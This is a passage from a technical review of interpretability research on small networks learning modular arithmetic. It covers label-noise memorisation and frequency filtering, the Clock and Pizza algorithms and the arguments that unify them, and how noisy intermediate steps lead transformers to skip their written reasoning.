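For p = 113 and ξ = 0.1, that is about 2 partners compared with 0.2. The wrong labels' advantage shrinks as ξ grows, which matches Liu and Lu's observation. The calculation applies only to the start of training, while the weights are small.

Liu and Lu suggest that the effect extends beyond arithmetic, because they also saw it on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. After one pass with 5% wrong labels, accuracy was 10.9% on the wrong labels and 2.9% on the correct ones. This is weak evidence, because 10.9% is close to guessing among ten digits. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network that is right 2.9% of the time will match 97.1/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels without having stored any of them. After the second pass, accuracy on the correct labels had already risen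 to 46%.

### Recovering the rule from a failed network

A network may give poor outputs even though its weights contain most of the rule. Liu and Lu tested this with *frequency filtering*. For each hidden unit, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights and deleted all other frequencies from the unit's three weight lists, without any further training.

At 80% noise, about 5,100 of the 6,384 training answers are wrong, and the correct ones cover only a tenth of the addition table. Sufficiently wide networks trained on this data did badly on the test questions, but answered nearly all of them correctly after filtering deleted some of their frequencies. A network built from the deleted frequencies repeated many of the wrong training answers and did poorly on the test.

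One objection is that the filter supplies the rule itself, since Liu and Lu knew in advance that the solution consists of waves. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, ran a control with networks of 256 ReLU units, trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. He read off each unit's main frequency and the starting position, or *phase*, of each of its three waves. He then discarded the trained weights and built a new network from ideal waves with those frequencies and phases. The table gives the average accuracy on unseen pairs over 15 seeds.

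| Label noise ξ | Trained network | Rebuilt from its frequencies and phases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

When Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights, the rebuilt network scored about 1%, no better than guessing. So the waves alone are not enough, and the phases must come from training. In the units that carry the rule, the phase of the output wave equals the sum of the two input phases, which makes the units agree on a + b. This relation held for the most periodic units at every noise level, although there were fewer such units as the noise increased.

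As noise rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of the trained networks fell from 93% to 5%, while that of the rebuilt networks fell by little more than one point. A network may therefore still have learned the rule even when its accuracy collapses in what looks like a sharp transition from computing to memorising. Some parts of its weights may contain the rule while others, which store the errors, distort its answers to new questions.

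The rule can also be present before a network generalises. Swaroop rebuilt networks from copies saved when training accuracy first reached 99%. Those copies got almost none of the unseen pairs right, but the rebuilt versions scored 85% without noise and 68% at 30% noise. This agrees with Nanda's finding that the rotation circuit forms before test accuracy jumps.

However, an unfiltered network with 0.4% test accuracy does not add correctly in practice. It contains frequencies and phases that someone who already knows the method can use to build a network that adds. Liu and Lu note that filtering requires knowing the structure of the solution in advance. Replacing a trained network's ReLU units with squaring units requires less knowledge. When they did this, test accuracy stayed the same or rose, and the network repeated fewer errors.

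### How cleanly the units divide

In the coexistence network, the units' IPR scores fall into two groups. Doshi and colleagues conclude that "distinct and independent sub-networks" handle the rule and the errors, and their pruning test supports this. Liu and Lu found a less clear division. They ranked units by IPR, or by the largest contribution a unit could make to the output, and kept the top-ranked share that did best on a separate set of questions. This raised test accuracy, particularly when there was little noise, but far less than frequency filtering of the whole network did. Filtering only the selected units also recovered less accuracy than filtering all the units, so the discarded units must have held part of the rule.

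In wide enough networks, the units selected for the rule did not overlap with the smallest group of units that could still reproduce the errors. A separate group can therefore be enough to produce each behaviour, even though it doesn't contain everything the network has learned about that behaviour.

The two pruning tests also started from networks with different test accuracy. Doshi's coexistence network already answered nearly all the test questions correctly, so its test accuracy could not show whether the removed units had carried part of the rule. Liu and Lu's networks failed many test questions, which left more accuracy to recover. Doshi's appendix shows that the low-IPR units not only store errors but also cancel unwanted terms in the output of the periodic units, so removing them can raise the loss even when accuracy stays the same. The papers also differ in the type of hidden unit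 and the loss function. Running both tests on the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from those choices.

### What happens in transformers

In the paper that introduced grokking, Power and colleagues had already added wrong answers to the training data of their two-layer transformers, giving up to 3,000 equations the answers of other, randomly chosen equations. All the models reached 100% training accuracy at some point, so they had stored the errors. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on generalisation, but with more, the models needed more data to generalise. This doesn't rule out inversion later in training, since Doshi's networks also stored the errors before dropping them.

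Other experiments found that models tolerate a small share of errors. The transformer in *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) grokked consistently when up to 10% of the training labels were shuffled, and its generalisation deteriorated beyond that. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used ordinary four-digit addition and questions that require combining two facts, rather than modular arithmetic. Memorising a small share of wrong answers did little harm to a model's ability to solve new problems in these tasks too.

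Doshi and colleagues repeated the mapping with one-layer transformers, using three seeds. Stronger weight decay again favoured the rule over the errors and made the embedding weights more periodic. Full inversion required weight decay. Dropout worked less well than in the two-layer networks, and rates above 0.1 did not help. These results support a similar map for transformers, but the periodicity of the embedding weights doesn't show which later parts of the model store the errors.

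Liu and Lu's appendix reports one test of frequency filtering on a transformer, in which they kept the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer and removed the others. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, while accuracy on the correct training labels fell only to 98.1%. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. The stored errors had therefore obscured part of what this transformer had learned too, although filtering helped much less than in the two-layer networks at high noise. Since the filter changed only the output layer and left more than a third of the frequencies in place, it may have missed some of the stored errors.

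## Attention and width: the Clock and Pizza methods, and whether they differ

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition with correct answers and plenty of data, varying the models' width and how freely they could use attention. They found two methods, which they named *Clock* and *Pizza*. Models using either method answered every question correctly, so accuracy does not reveal which one a model learned. By contrast, when the amount of data or the share of wrong labels changed what a network learned, its accuracy on some set of questions changed too. Two papers from 2025 argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm.

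### Adding 8 and 6 both ways

Clock is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found. To add the angles of the two inputs, the network has to multiply the sines and cosines of one number by those of the other. With w = 2πk/p for a frequency k, the logit for each possible answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a clock face, w is 30 degrees, so for 8 + 6 the correct answer, 2, scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87.

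Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which doesn't require multiplying them together. On the clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, so their midpoint is at 210 degrees, 87% of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which have the same sum modulo 12, is in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with this sum lie on one straight line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the points closest to a given line form two opposite pizza slices.

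The network still has to turn 210 degrees and 30 degrees into the same answer. Doubling the angles does this, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees are the same direction, the position of 2. A feed-forward layer can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, since

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value between them. The midpoint of 8 and 6 has the coordinates −0.75 and −0.43. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.32, the horizontal coordinate of the new point. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives a vertical coordinate of 0.61. The new point is at about 63 degrees, and the nearest hour is 2.

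Trained networks use many more units for this step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, showed that the feed-forward layer approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn of φ. Each hidden unit has its own value of φ and contributes one narrow rectangle to the area under the curve. In their main model, the rectangles came within 3–5% of the exact integral.

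The midpoint's distance from the centre also affects the result, so the Pizza logit has an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 8 + 6, the factor is 0.87. The answer 2 therefore scores 0.87 and its neighbours score 0.75, so 2 still has the highest score.

### Why one pizza is not enough

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, although all three pairs have different sums. For each pair, the factor is cos 90° = 0, so every possible answer gets a logit of 0 and the network can't distinguish the pairs.

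It can solve this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, and their main Pizza model had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 17, where the factor is only 0.03. The factor is 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two circles, so the model can still use them to find the right answer.

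To test this, they kept one circle in the embedding table and deleted the rest. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the model failed at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. Accuracy with three circles was much higher, though the paper gives 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another. Their Clock model scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with only one did not depend on a − b.

The Pizza model also had three further circles, each with double the frequency of a main circle. Doubling brings opposite numbers together. On the clock face, 1 moves to 60 degrees and 7 moves to 420 degrees, which is the same place. A doubled circle contributes

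−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

and for 1 + 7 the first part equals 1, so the correct answer gets a full score exactly where the main circle gives it nothing. Zhong and colleagues concluded that these extra circles help mainly early in training, because the finished model hardly needed them to answer correctly.

### Turning attention down

Because attention weights depend on the inputs, an attention layer allows a network to multiply one input by another. Zhong and colleagues controlled this with an *attention rate* r. Each attention head uses the weight

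r × (learned weight) + (1 − r).

If a head has learned the weights 0.9 and 0.1 for the two numbers, a rate of r = 0.5 changes them to 0.95 and 0.55. At r = 1 the model is an ordinary transformer. At r = 0 both weights are always 1 and the layer can only add vectors, so the model is in effect a feed-forward network without attention.

They trained one-layer models on 80% of the 3,481 pairs, with attention rates from 0 to 1 and widths from 32 to 512. They used two measures to identify each model's method automatically.

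*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a logit responds to the same small change in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. In Pizza, the responses are the same because only the sum of the two vectors matters. In Clock, the network multiplies the vectors, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The main model with constant attention scored 99.37%, and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%.

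To calculate *distance irrelevance*, Zhong and colleagues grouped the input pairs by their difference a − b, then divided the average spread of the correct answer's logit within a group by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit, as in Pizza, while a value near 1 means it has little influence, as in Clock. The two main models scored 0.17 and 0.85.

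At low attention rates most models looked like Pizza on these measures, and at high rates most looked like Clock. The boundary was almost a straight line when attention rate was plotted against width, with wider models needing a higher rate to look like Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because a wider model has more powerful linear layers, while an attention head still gives each number a single weight. They tested the trend on models of width 1,024 with full attention, and after several attempts they got one that counted as Pizza on both measures. The boundary also appeared when they changed the activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign.

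Accuracy stays at 100% across the boundary because it depends only on which answer has the highest logit, and with enough circles that is the correct answer under either formula. Zhong and colleagues also discarded every run that had not reached perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs. Most runs did reach it, but discarding the rest meant that the map could not have shown a dip in accuracy near the boundary.

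### How sharp the boundary is

The main map includes only models whose embeddings form clean circles, which was true of just 34.31% of the one-layer models. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those models add. Circles were rarer in deeper models, at 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the one-layer models without filtering for circles, the pattern was noisier.

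The boundary line also depends on cut-offs. The paper classifies models by whether gradient symmetricity is above 98% and whether distance irrelevance is below 0.6, then fits a line between the classes. This gives a line whether the change is sudden or gradual. The paper's introduction calls the transitions "sharp", but its discussion of the results describes a continuous change and suggests that some models are hybrids, with some circles working as Clock and others as Pizza. The method can apparently also change during training. In one model with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

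### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza carry out the same plan. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

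In a network, each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way, except that it favours a group of answers close together on its circle instead of an exact set. Only the correct answer gets strong support from every frequency. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies for addition modulo n, the paper proves that the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as

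m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough, and making n a hundred times larger raises the number only to nine. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically, both in transformers with constant or learned attention and in networks without attention. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* makes the same argument and gives nearly identical growth rates for the Clock and Pizza architectures.

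This result doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can be very different, and compare them to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their data differently. Their plan is also very general, because the proof that hidden units favour groups of nearby answers applies to any units that compute waves. The proof therefore can't be used to distinguish between two wave-based methods.

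### The disc in the Clock model

Some of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that Clock does not occur naturally in the networks Zhong and colleagues studied (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*).

They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza models and looked at what the hidden units of the feed-forward layer receive from the attention layer. If attention had already added the angles, as Zhong and colleagues describe, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point on a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc in both models, as midpoints do. They examined one group of units from each model, and in both groups two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Because these were the original models, differences in training can't explain the result.

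Their theorem explains why a disc might appear. It assumes that the input to each hidden unit is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b with the same frequency:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

The phases φ and ψ are the starting positions of the two waves. If they are equal in every unit, each unit receives a mixture of two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the pairs lie on a disc. If the phases differ, the units keep four quantities separate, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one angle gives the position around the ring and the other gives the position around the tube. Under these assumptions, the pairs cannot lie on the circle that Clock requires.

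The theorem gives a disc only if the phases match exactly. Any mismatch produces a torus, but the torus is almost flat when the mismatch is small. It therefore matters how closely the phases match in real networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated this in 703 networks of each type by finding the input pair that activated each hidden unit most strongly, which should have a = b when the phases match. These pairs were mostly near a = b with both constant and learned attention. They were spread widely in feed-forward networks that receive the two vectors side by side instead of added together, and those networks formed a torus.

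They also counted the holes in each shape to distinguish a disc, which has none, from a circle, which has one loop, and a torus, which has two loops and a cavity. In 100 runs of each design, with one to three layers, the first layer usually formed a disc under either kind of attention, and later stages moved towards a circle.

When they applied the two older measures to their own networks, the results for constant and learned attention overlapped. They conclude that the two kinds of network are very close on every measure, but their figures support this less well for gradient symmetricity. The table gives the statistical distance between groups of networks, where 0 means identical distributions. The distances are best compared within a row.

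| Property measured | Constant and learned attention | Constant attention and side-by-side inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input pair with the strongest response | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.35 |

The difference in gradient symmetricity between the two kinds of attention is more than half as large as that between the designs that form a disc and those that form a torus. The paper's appendix describes this difference as "very strong".

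### How one disc can give different measurements

The disc shows where the 3,481 real input pairs end up, while a gradient shows how the network would respond if a number's vector moved slightly, which never happens in normal use. Two networks can therefore treat every real pair in nearly the same way and still have different gradients. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few hidden units in the learned-attention models respond partly to a wave in a + b, so attention does some multiplication. They describe this as a weak non-linear step alongside the midpoint calculation.

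The logits are also a poor guide to the method. Yip and colleagues trained models with constant attention, which ought to use Pizza, and found that the Clock formula fitted the complete logits of their main model better. It explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula explained 86%. The reason was the doubled frequency, which appeared as the second-strongest wave in about 84% of the hidden units across their models. Suppose a doubled circle has 0.4 times the weight of the main one. The combined factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) is then

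|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 0.4 cos(w(a − b)).

The combined factor is 0.6 when a and b are equal and 0.4 when they are opposite, and never rises much above 0.7. The Pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. The model therefore uses midpoints but produces logits close to Clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had found the opposite, with the Pizza formula explaining about 99% of the variation in their constant-attention model and the Clock formula about 75%. But they measured this after isolating one circle at a time, which removes the doubled circle. Both results can be right, since the extra circles may make little difference to accuracy, as Zhong and colleagues found, but still change the logits considerably.

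### What remains of the transition

The change in measured behaviour is real, since it appeared in many runs and several variants of the experiment. Gradient symmetricity also still separates the two kinds of attention in the later networks, though not in every case.

The evidence for a change of algorithm is much weaker. Zhong and colleagues defined Clock by what happens between the embeddings and the logits, but the disc in their own Clock model is inconsistent with the middle step of that account. The evidence better supports the view that most of the computation is the same in both kinds of model, with attention adding more multiplication as the attention rate rises. This view also fits the continuous change and the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues described. Clock and Pizza are the same when described only as several frequencies combining to select one answer, but that description leaves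 out the differences their experiment measured.

Papers from 2026 still use the older names. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that one task can have multiple solutions, and also cites the work that unifies them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard transformer for modular addition as using Clock. For their two-layer networks without attention, He and colleagues describe the method as a majority vote among frequencies, which fits the more general account.

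Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared only constant attention (rate 0) and fully learned attention (rate 1), and used different learning rates and weight decay for each. Measuring the phases and gradients in the same models at attention rates between 0 and 1 would show whether the internal computation changes at the boundary that Zhong and colleagues drew.

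## Noise in the written steps: from following the reasoning to ignoring it

Researchers had to measure the network's internals to distinguish Clock from Pizza. When a model writes out an intermediate step before its answer, they can instead change that step and see whether the answer changes.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong studied how errors in the training data determine whether a model learns stepwise reasoning, which uses the written step, or skip-step reasoning, which goes straight from the question to the answer. Models trained on clean data followed the written step, but when too many of the steps in the training data were wrong, the models learned to ignore them.

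### Errors in the question and errors in the step

Each training example is a chain like this one, with all arithmetic modulo 97:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

Wang and colleagues generated correct chains and then put errors into some of them. With probability ε₁ they replaced numbers in the question with random ones, and with probability ε₂ they did the same to the intermediate step. They never changed the final answer, so it is always correct for the original question, even when the question or step before it has changed. In the label-noise experiments, by contrast, the questions were correct and some answers were wrong.

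If noise changes the question to 2 × 40 − 19, only the written step still gives the correct answer, 96. If noise instead changes the step to 55 − 19, the model can get 96 only by working from the question. A model therefore predicts the answer better if it relies on whichever of the two is wrong less often.

The standard model is a transformer with three layers, two attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Training used 2 million examples over 62,500 steps, with a small amount of weight decay. The loss includes every token after the question, so the model has to learn to write the intermediate step as well as the answer, whichever strategy it uses to get the answer.

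The training data contains each of the 97³ = 912,673 possible questions about twice on average. A network of this size has roughly 590,000 weights outside its embeddings, so it is unlikely to store all those answers separately. In skip-step reasoning here, the network probably computes the answer internally, unlike the memorising solutions in modular addition.

### The threshold

After training, Wang and colleagues replaced numbers in the steps that each model wrote and measured how often its top answer stayed the same, which they call the *interventional non-flip rate*. The rate is near 0 for a model that reasons stepwise and near 1 for one that skips the step.

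After training on clean chains, the rate was close to 0. Wang and colleagues then varied the step noise while holding the question noise at 1%, 10%, 30% or 50%. The rate stayed low up to a critical level of step noise and rose steeply beyond it. They found the same pattern with arithmetic modulo 83.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows where one would expect the critical level to be. Take 10,000 training chains with 1% question noise and 10% step noise. In 990 of them only the step is wrong, in 90 only the question is wrong, and in 10 both are wrong. When the question and the step lead to different answers, the question's answer is therefore right in 990 out of 1,090 cases, or about 91%, and the step's answer is right in about 8%. (This ignores the rare cases in which a random number happens to give the right result.) In general, the odds of the question's answer against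 the step's answer are

(1 − ε₁)ε₂ : ε₁(1 − ε₂).

The odds are even when ε₁ = ε₂. A model that made the best possible use of its training data would follow the step when steps contain fewer errors than questions, and the question otherwise.

Yiqiao Zhong, one of the paper's three authors, reports in a blog post, *emergent reasoning* (2026), that the trained models still reason stepwise when the step noise ε₂ is slightly larger than the question noise ε₁. The question is then more reliable than the written step, so the models must favour the step for some other reason. It is hard to tell how strong this preference is, because the tested levels of step noise are far apart. With 10% question noise, for example, the next level above 10% step noise is 30%.

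The non-flip rate can also rise more suddenly than the model's predictions change, because it depends only on the top answer. Suppose the question noise is 10% and the model makes the best possible predictions. When the question and the step conflict at 9% step noise, the model gives the question's answer a probability of 45% and the step's answer 50%. At 11% step noise, it gives the question's answer 50% and the step's answer 45%. Each probability moves by about five points, but the top answer changes in every conflicting case, so the non-flip rate jumps from about 0 to 1.

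Wang and colleagues also used measures that don't have this weakness. They compared the model's full set of answer probabilities before and after the intervention, and found that changing the step had less and less effect as step noise increased. They also measured the share of correct answers that followed a wrong step when the model made the mistake itself. That share rose with step noise, even after they allowed for the larger number of wrong steps. These measures support the finding that noisy steps make models rely on the question, but they are less informative about how abruptly this happens.

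### Why models follow the step on clean data

Both strategies fit clean chains perfectly, so the data can't explain why models prefer the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn the simpler of two functions that fit the data equally well. Getting 96 from 18 − 19 takes one operation on two numbers, with 9,409 possible cases, while getting it from 2 × 9 − 19 takes two operations on three numbers, with 912,673 possible cases.

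If this explanation is right, a harder question should make models more likely to follow the step. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions of the form (a + b) × c − d. Modulo 29, one such chain is

(3 + 5) × 4 − 6 → 3 − 6 → 26.

The written step is still a single subtraction, but computing the answer from the question now takes three operations. As predicted, the models tolerated more step noise before they switched to skip-step reasoning. But the researchers also lowered the modulus from 97 to 29, which reduced the number of possible steps to 841. This made the written step easier, so the extra operation may not account for the whole change.

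Another possible explanation is position. The step stands immediately before the answer, and the model might simply rely on the nearest expression. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues swapped the two expressions in clean training data:

18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96.

The model still computed the answer from 18 − 19, even though that expression was now further away. The non-flip rate was 0 in both orders, and changing the simple expression altered the answer probabilities by similar amounts (24.7 and 26.0 on the paper's scale). This is good evidence that simplicity matters more than position, at least on clean data.

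Whether a model counts as skipping a step depends on the order of the expressions. After the swap, a model that uses the simple expression ignores the longer one between it and the answer, so the same preference now counts as skipping. Wang and colleagues' measure based on the model's own mistakes reflects this. In their table, the share of wrong intermediate expressions that still led to a correct answer was 0 in the original order and 1 after the swap. Their text reverses these figures, but only the table fits the definition, since a model that computes from a wrong step should get a wrong answer.

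### Questions with a shortcut

Some questions make it easy to guess the answer without the intermediate step. Wang and colleagues studied this with chains of the form

(a ± b) × c → d × c → answer

modulo 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the rest of the question contains. They treated c = 0, c = 2 and c = 19 as shortcuts that often lead to 0, and compared 1,000 such questions with an ordinary test set. They conclude that shortcuts encourage skip-step reasoning.

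Some of the three values are better shortcuts than others. With c = 19, the answer is 0 whenever d is even, which is half the time. With c = 2, it is 0 only when d is 0 or 19, which is about 5% of the time.

The paper also describes its main result inconsistently. It reports a lower non-flip rate on the shortcut questions and takes this as a sign of more skipping, but by its own definition a lower rate means less skipping. Its other measures indicate more skipping on these questions, so "lower" is probably a mistake for "higher".

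A higher non-flip rate on the shortcut questions would still not prove the point. If the intervention replaces only d, the answer to 0 × d stays at 0 even for a model that follows every step. Suppose a model always computes d × c from the written step, and the three shortcut values are equally common. Replacing d at random would leave its answer unchanged in about 52% of the shortcut questions, compared with about 8% of ordinary ones, even though it used the same strategy on both. A fairer test would change the step only in ways that change the result, and count how often the model's answer changes with it.

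### Four phases in one run

The strategy can also change within a single training run. Wang and colleagues followed a model trained with 1% question noise and 10% step noise, or (ε₁, ε₂) = (0.01, 0.1). They compared its answer probabilities with three reference patterns: all the probability on the step's answer, all of it on the question's answer, and a uniform distribution, which gives each of the 97 numbers the same probability. They measured the distance between the model's probabilities and each pattern using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

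The run went through four phases:

1. **Format.** Within the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to put the operators and arrows in the right places.
2. **Stepwise reasoning.** It computed the answer from the written step and was right about 90% of the time, since 10% of the steps were wrong.
3. **Mixed reasoning.** It gave the right answer when the question and the step agreed. When they conflicted, its probabilities came close to uniform. Overall accuracy stayed at about 90%.
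4. **Skip-step reasoning.** It computed the answer from the question, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

In the mixed phase, the model's uncertainty rose for a time while its training loss kept falling. Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when a model gives one answer all the probability and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. Most of the steep drops in loss came when the model moved from one phase to the next.

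The model learned the less reliable strategy first, which fits a simplicity bias. Subtraction is quick to learn and gets 90% of the answers right. Training still penalises the remaining errors, and the model can correct most of them only by using the question.

Other noise levels led to other final strategies. At (0.1, 0.01), where the step is more reliable than the question, the model remained stepwise. At (0.1, 0.1) it was still in the mixed phase when training ended.

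### What the best predictions would look like

Wang and colleagues explain the outcome at equal noise by correctly stating that a combination of question and step gives the lowest loss. However, that combination is very different from the mixed mode.

Of 10,000 chains at (0.1, 0.1), 900 have only the step wrong, 900 have only the question wrong, and 100 have both wrong. When the step and the question conflict, the answer from each is therefore right about 47% of the time, and the other 95 numbers share the remaining 5% or so. The best prediction matches these frequencies, whereas a uniform prediction gives every number about 1%.

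The table shows how well each strategy would do on the final answer. These figures are calculated from the noise levels, not measured by Wang and colleagues. The calculations assume that a model using a single strategy is exactly as confident as that strategy's error rate warrants, and that a corrupted expression gives a random result.

| Strategy | Loss at (0.01, 0.1) | Accuracy | Loss at (0.1, 0.1) | Accuracy |
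|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.77 | 90% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Mixed, uniform in every conflict | 0.49 | 89% | 0.86 | 81% |
| Skip-step | 0.10 | 99% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Best possible | 0.04 | 99% | 0.21 | 90% |

At (0.01, 0.1), each phase has a lower loss than the phase that appeared before it. The calculation also explains why accuracy didn't improve in the mixed phase. When the question and the step conflict, the model spreads its probability. This lowers the loss because the model avoids being confidently wrong, but it doesn't get more answers right.

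At (0.1, 0.1), the mixed mode has four times the lowest possible loss. A fully uniform response to conflicts would give a slightly higher loss than stepwise reasoning. Since the training loss fell steadily, the real model probably still gave somewhat more probability to the two likely answers, or had been overconfident in the stepwise phase.

Results in the paper's appendix support the view that training stalls in the mixed mode. The model's distance from the best possible predictions fell to about zero at (0.01, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01), but not at (0.1, 0.1). Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss, or at a saddle point, where some changes would lower the loss but the slope is very slight. A longer run might show which it was. At (0.01, 0.1) the model left the mixed mode, so at those noise levels the mixed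 mode only delayed training.

### Does the model check its own work?

Wang and colleagues interpret the mixed mode as an early form of *self-verification*. They propose that the model compares the results of the question and the step and becomes uncertain when they differ. In his blog post, Zhong connects this with how large language models reflect on their own reasoning, and argues that the ability can begin before any training designed to teach it.

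A model halfway between the stepwise and skip-step strategies might give half its probability to each answer, which would produce an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. A uniform distribution over 97 numbers has an entropy of 4.57. Blending the two answers is therefore not enough to explain why entropy rises until predictions are nearly uniform, and the model must treat conflicting chains differently from consistent ones.

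But a model that had worked out both results and found that they differ could give each about half the probability, and its loss would be far lower. The mixed model makes almost no use of either result. It may have learned to detect conflicts, as Wang and colleagues believe, or its computation may work only when the question and the step lead to the same answer. Either would make the model highly uncertain on conflicting chains, but only the first is a check in the ordinary sense.

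They also looked for signs of a check inside the model. They compared consistent chains with conflicting ones on the largest value in the final layer's vector at the answer position and on the attention scores in that layer. At (0.01, 0.1), both differences rose sharply as the mixed phase began, then later declined.

The timing fits their interpretation, but the first measure is crude. It averages the size of the difference for each pair of examples, so ordinary variation between examples would make the result positive even if the network did not detect conflicts at all. A stronger test would find and remove the part of the network that supposedly makes the comparison, then check whether the model becomes confident again when the question and step conflict.

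Even if the model makes a comparison, it doesn't use the result to correct anything. It can't go back and rewrite the step, and the signal weakens as the model shifts to skip-step reasoning. "Conflict detection" would describe the finding more accurately than "self-verification".

### How training length and the seed move the threshold

The critical level of step noise applies to models trained for 62,500 steps. To see how it depends on training length, Wang and colleagues held the question noise at 10% and varied the step noise from 0.1% to 90%. They labelled the model at each stage of training with the closest of the three reference patterns. With low step noise, the model passed through two phases, and with more noise it reached a third and then a fourth. At high noise levels, longer training moved the models from stepwise towards skip-step reasoning.

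The threshold may therefore depend partly on when training stopped. If the written step is only slightly less reliable than the question, a model gains little by switching, so it may still be stepwise after 62,500 training steps. In that case, simplicity bias would have only delayed the switch. Training models for several times as long would show whether the threshold moves down to ε₂ = ε₁, where the best possible predictor switches from relying on the written step to relying on the question.

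The timing of the transitions varied across three random seeds, and in some cases the final phase did too. A critical noise level measured from a single run at each setting is therefore only a rough estimate. The labelling method can also make the boundaries look sharper than they are, because it always selects one of three patterns, even if the model lies between them. None of the three patterns is the 47–47 split that would be best at equal noise.

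The paper concludes that prolonged training on worked solutions may make models less faithful to their written steps. Its results support this only when the steps are less reliable than the questions. At (0.1, 0.01), the stepwise model's predictions were already close to the best possible, so further training could improve them only slightly.

The appendix reports that more question noise pushes models away from skip-step reasoning. This must be right, because errors in the question make it a worse basis for the answer. Another sentence in the paper misleadingly states that more question noise generally pushes models towards skip-step reasoning, but the experiment it refers to varied the step noise.

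In a blog post, Zhong hypothesizes more broadly that training on worked solutions with little noise may turn models that match patterns into models that reason causally, though he has not tested this beyond the synthetic task. The experiments suggest that the result depends more specifically on how the errors in the steps compare with those in the questions. If the questions are almost free of errors, even a few wrong steps can lead the model to ignore the written steps, provided it can compute the answer without them.

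### Deeper models skip sooner

Wang and colleagues repeated the run at (0.01, 0.1) with five layers instead of three. The deeper model also ended with skip-step reasoning but reached it much faster. Its non-flip rate dropped sharply and returned to 1 between steps 5,000 and 10,000, so it had only a short stepwise phase, and the temporary rise in entropy disappeared.

This fits the view that the mixed mode is a delay. To skip the written step, a network has to do the multiplication and then the subtraction internally, which is easier with more layers. This was harder for the three-layer model, which spent longer in the earlier phases.

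When Wang and colleagues gave the five-layer model a larger modulus, 113, the rise in entropy returned and the run again showed four phases. They take this as evidence that the phases persist in larger models. A more cautious reading is that the mixed phase becomes visible when the task is hard for the network's size. If so, it may be brief or absent in a model that can easily do the task internally.

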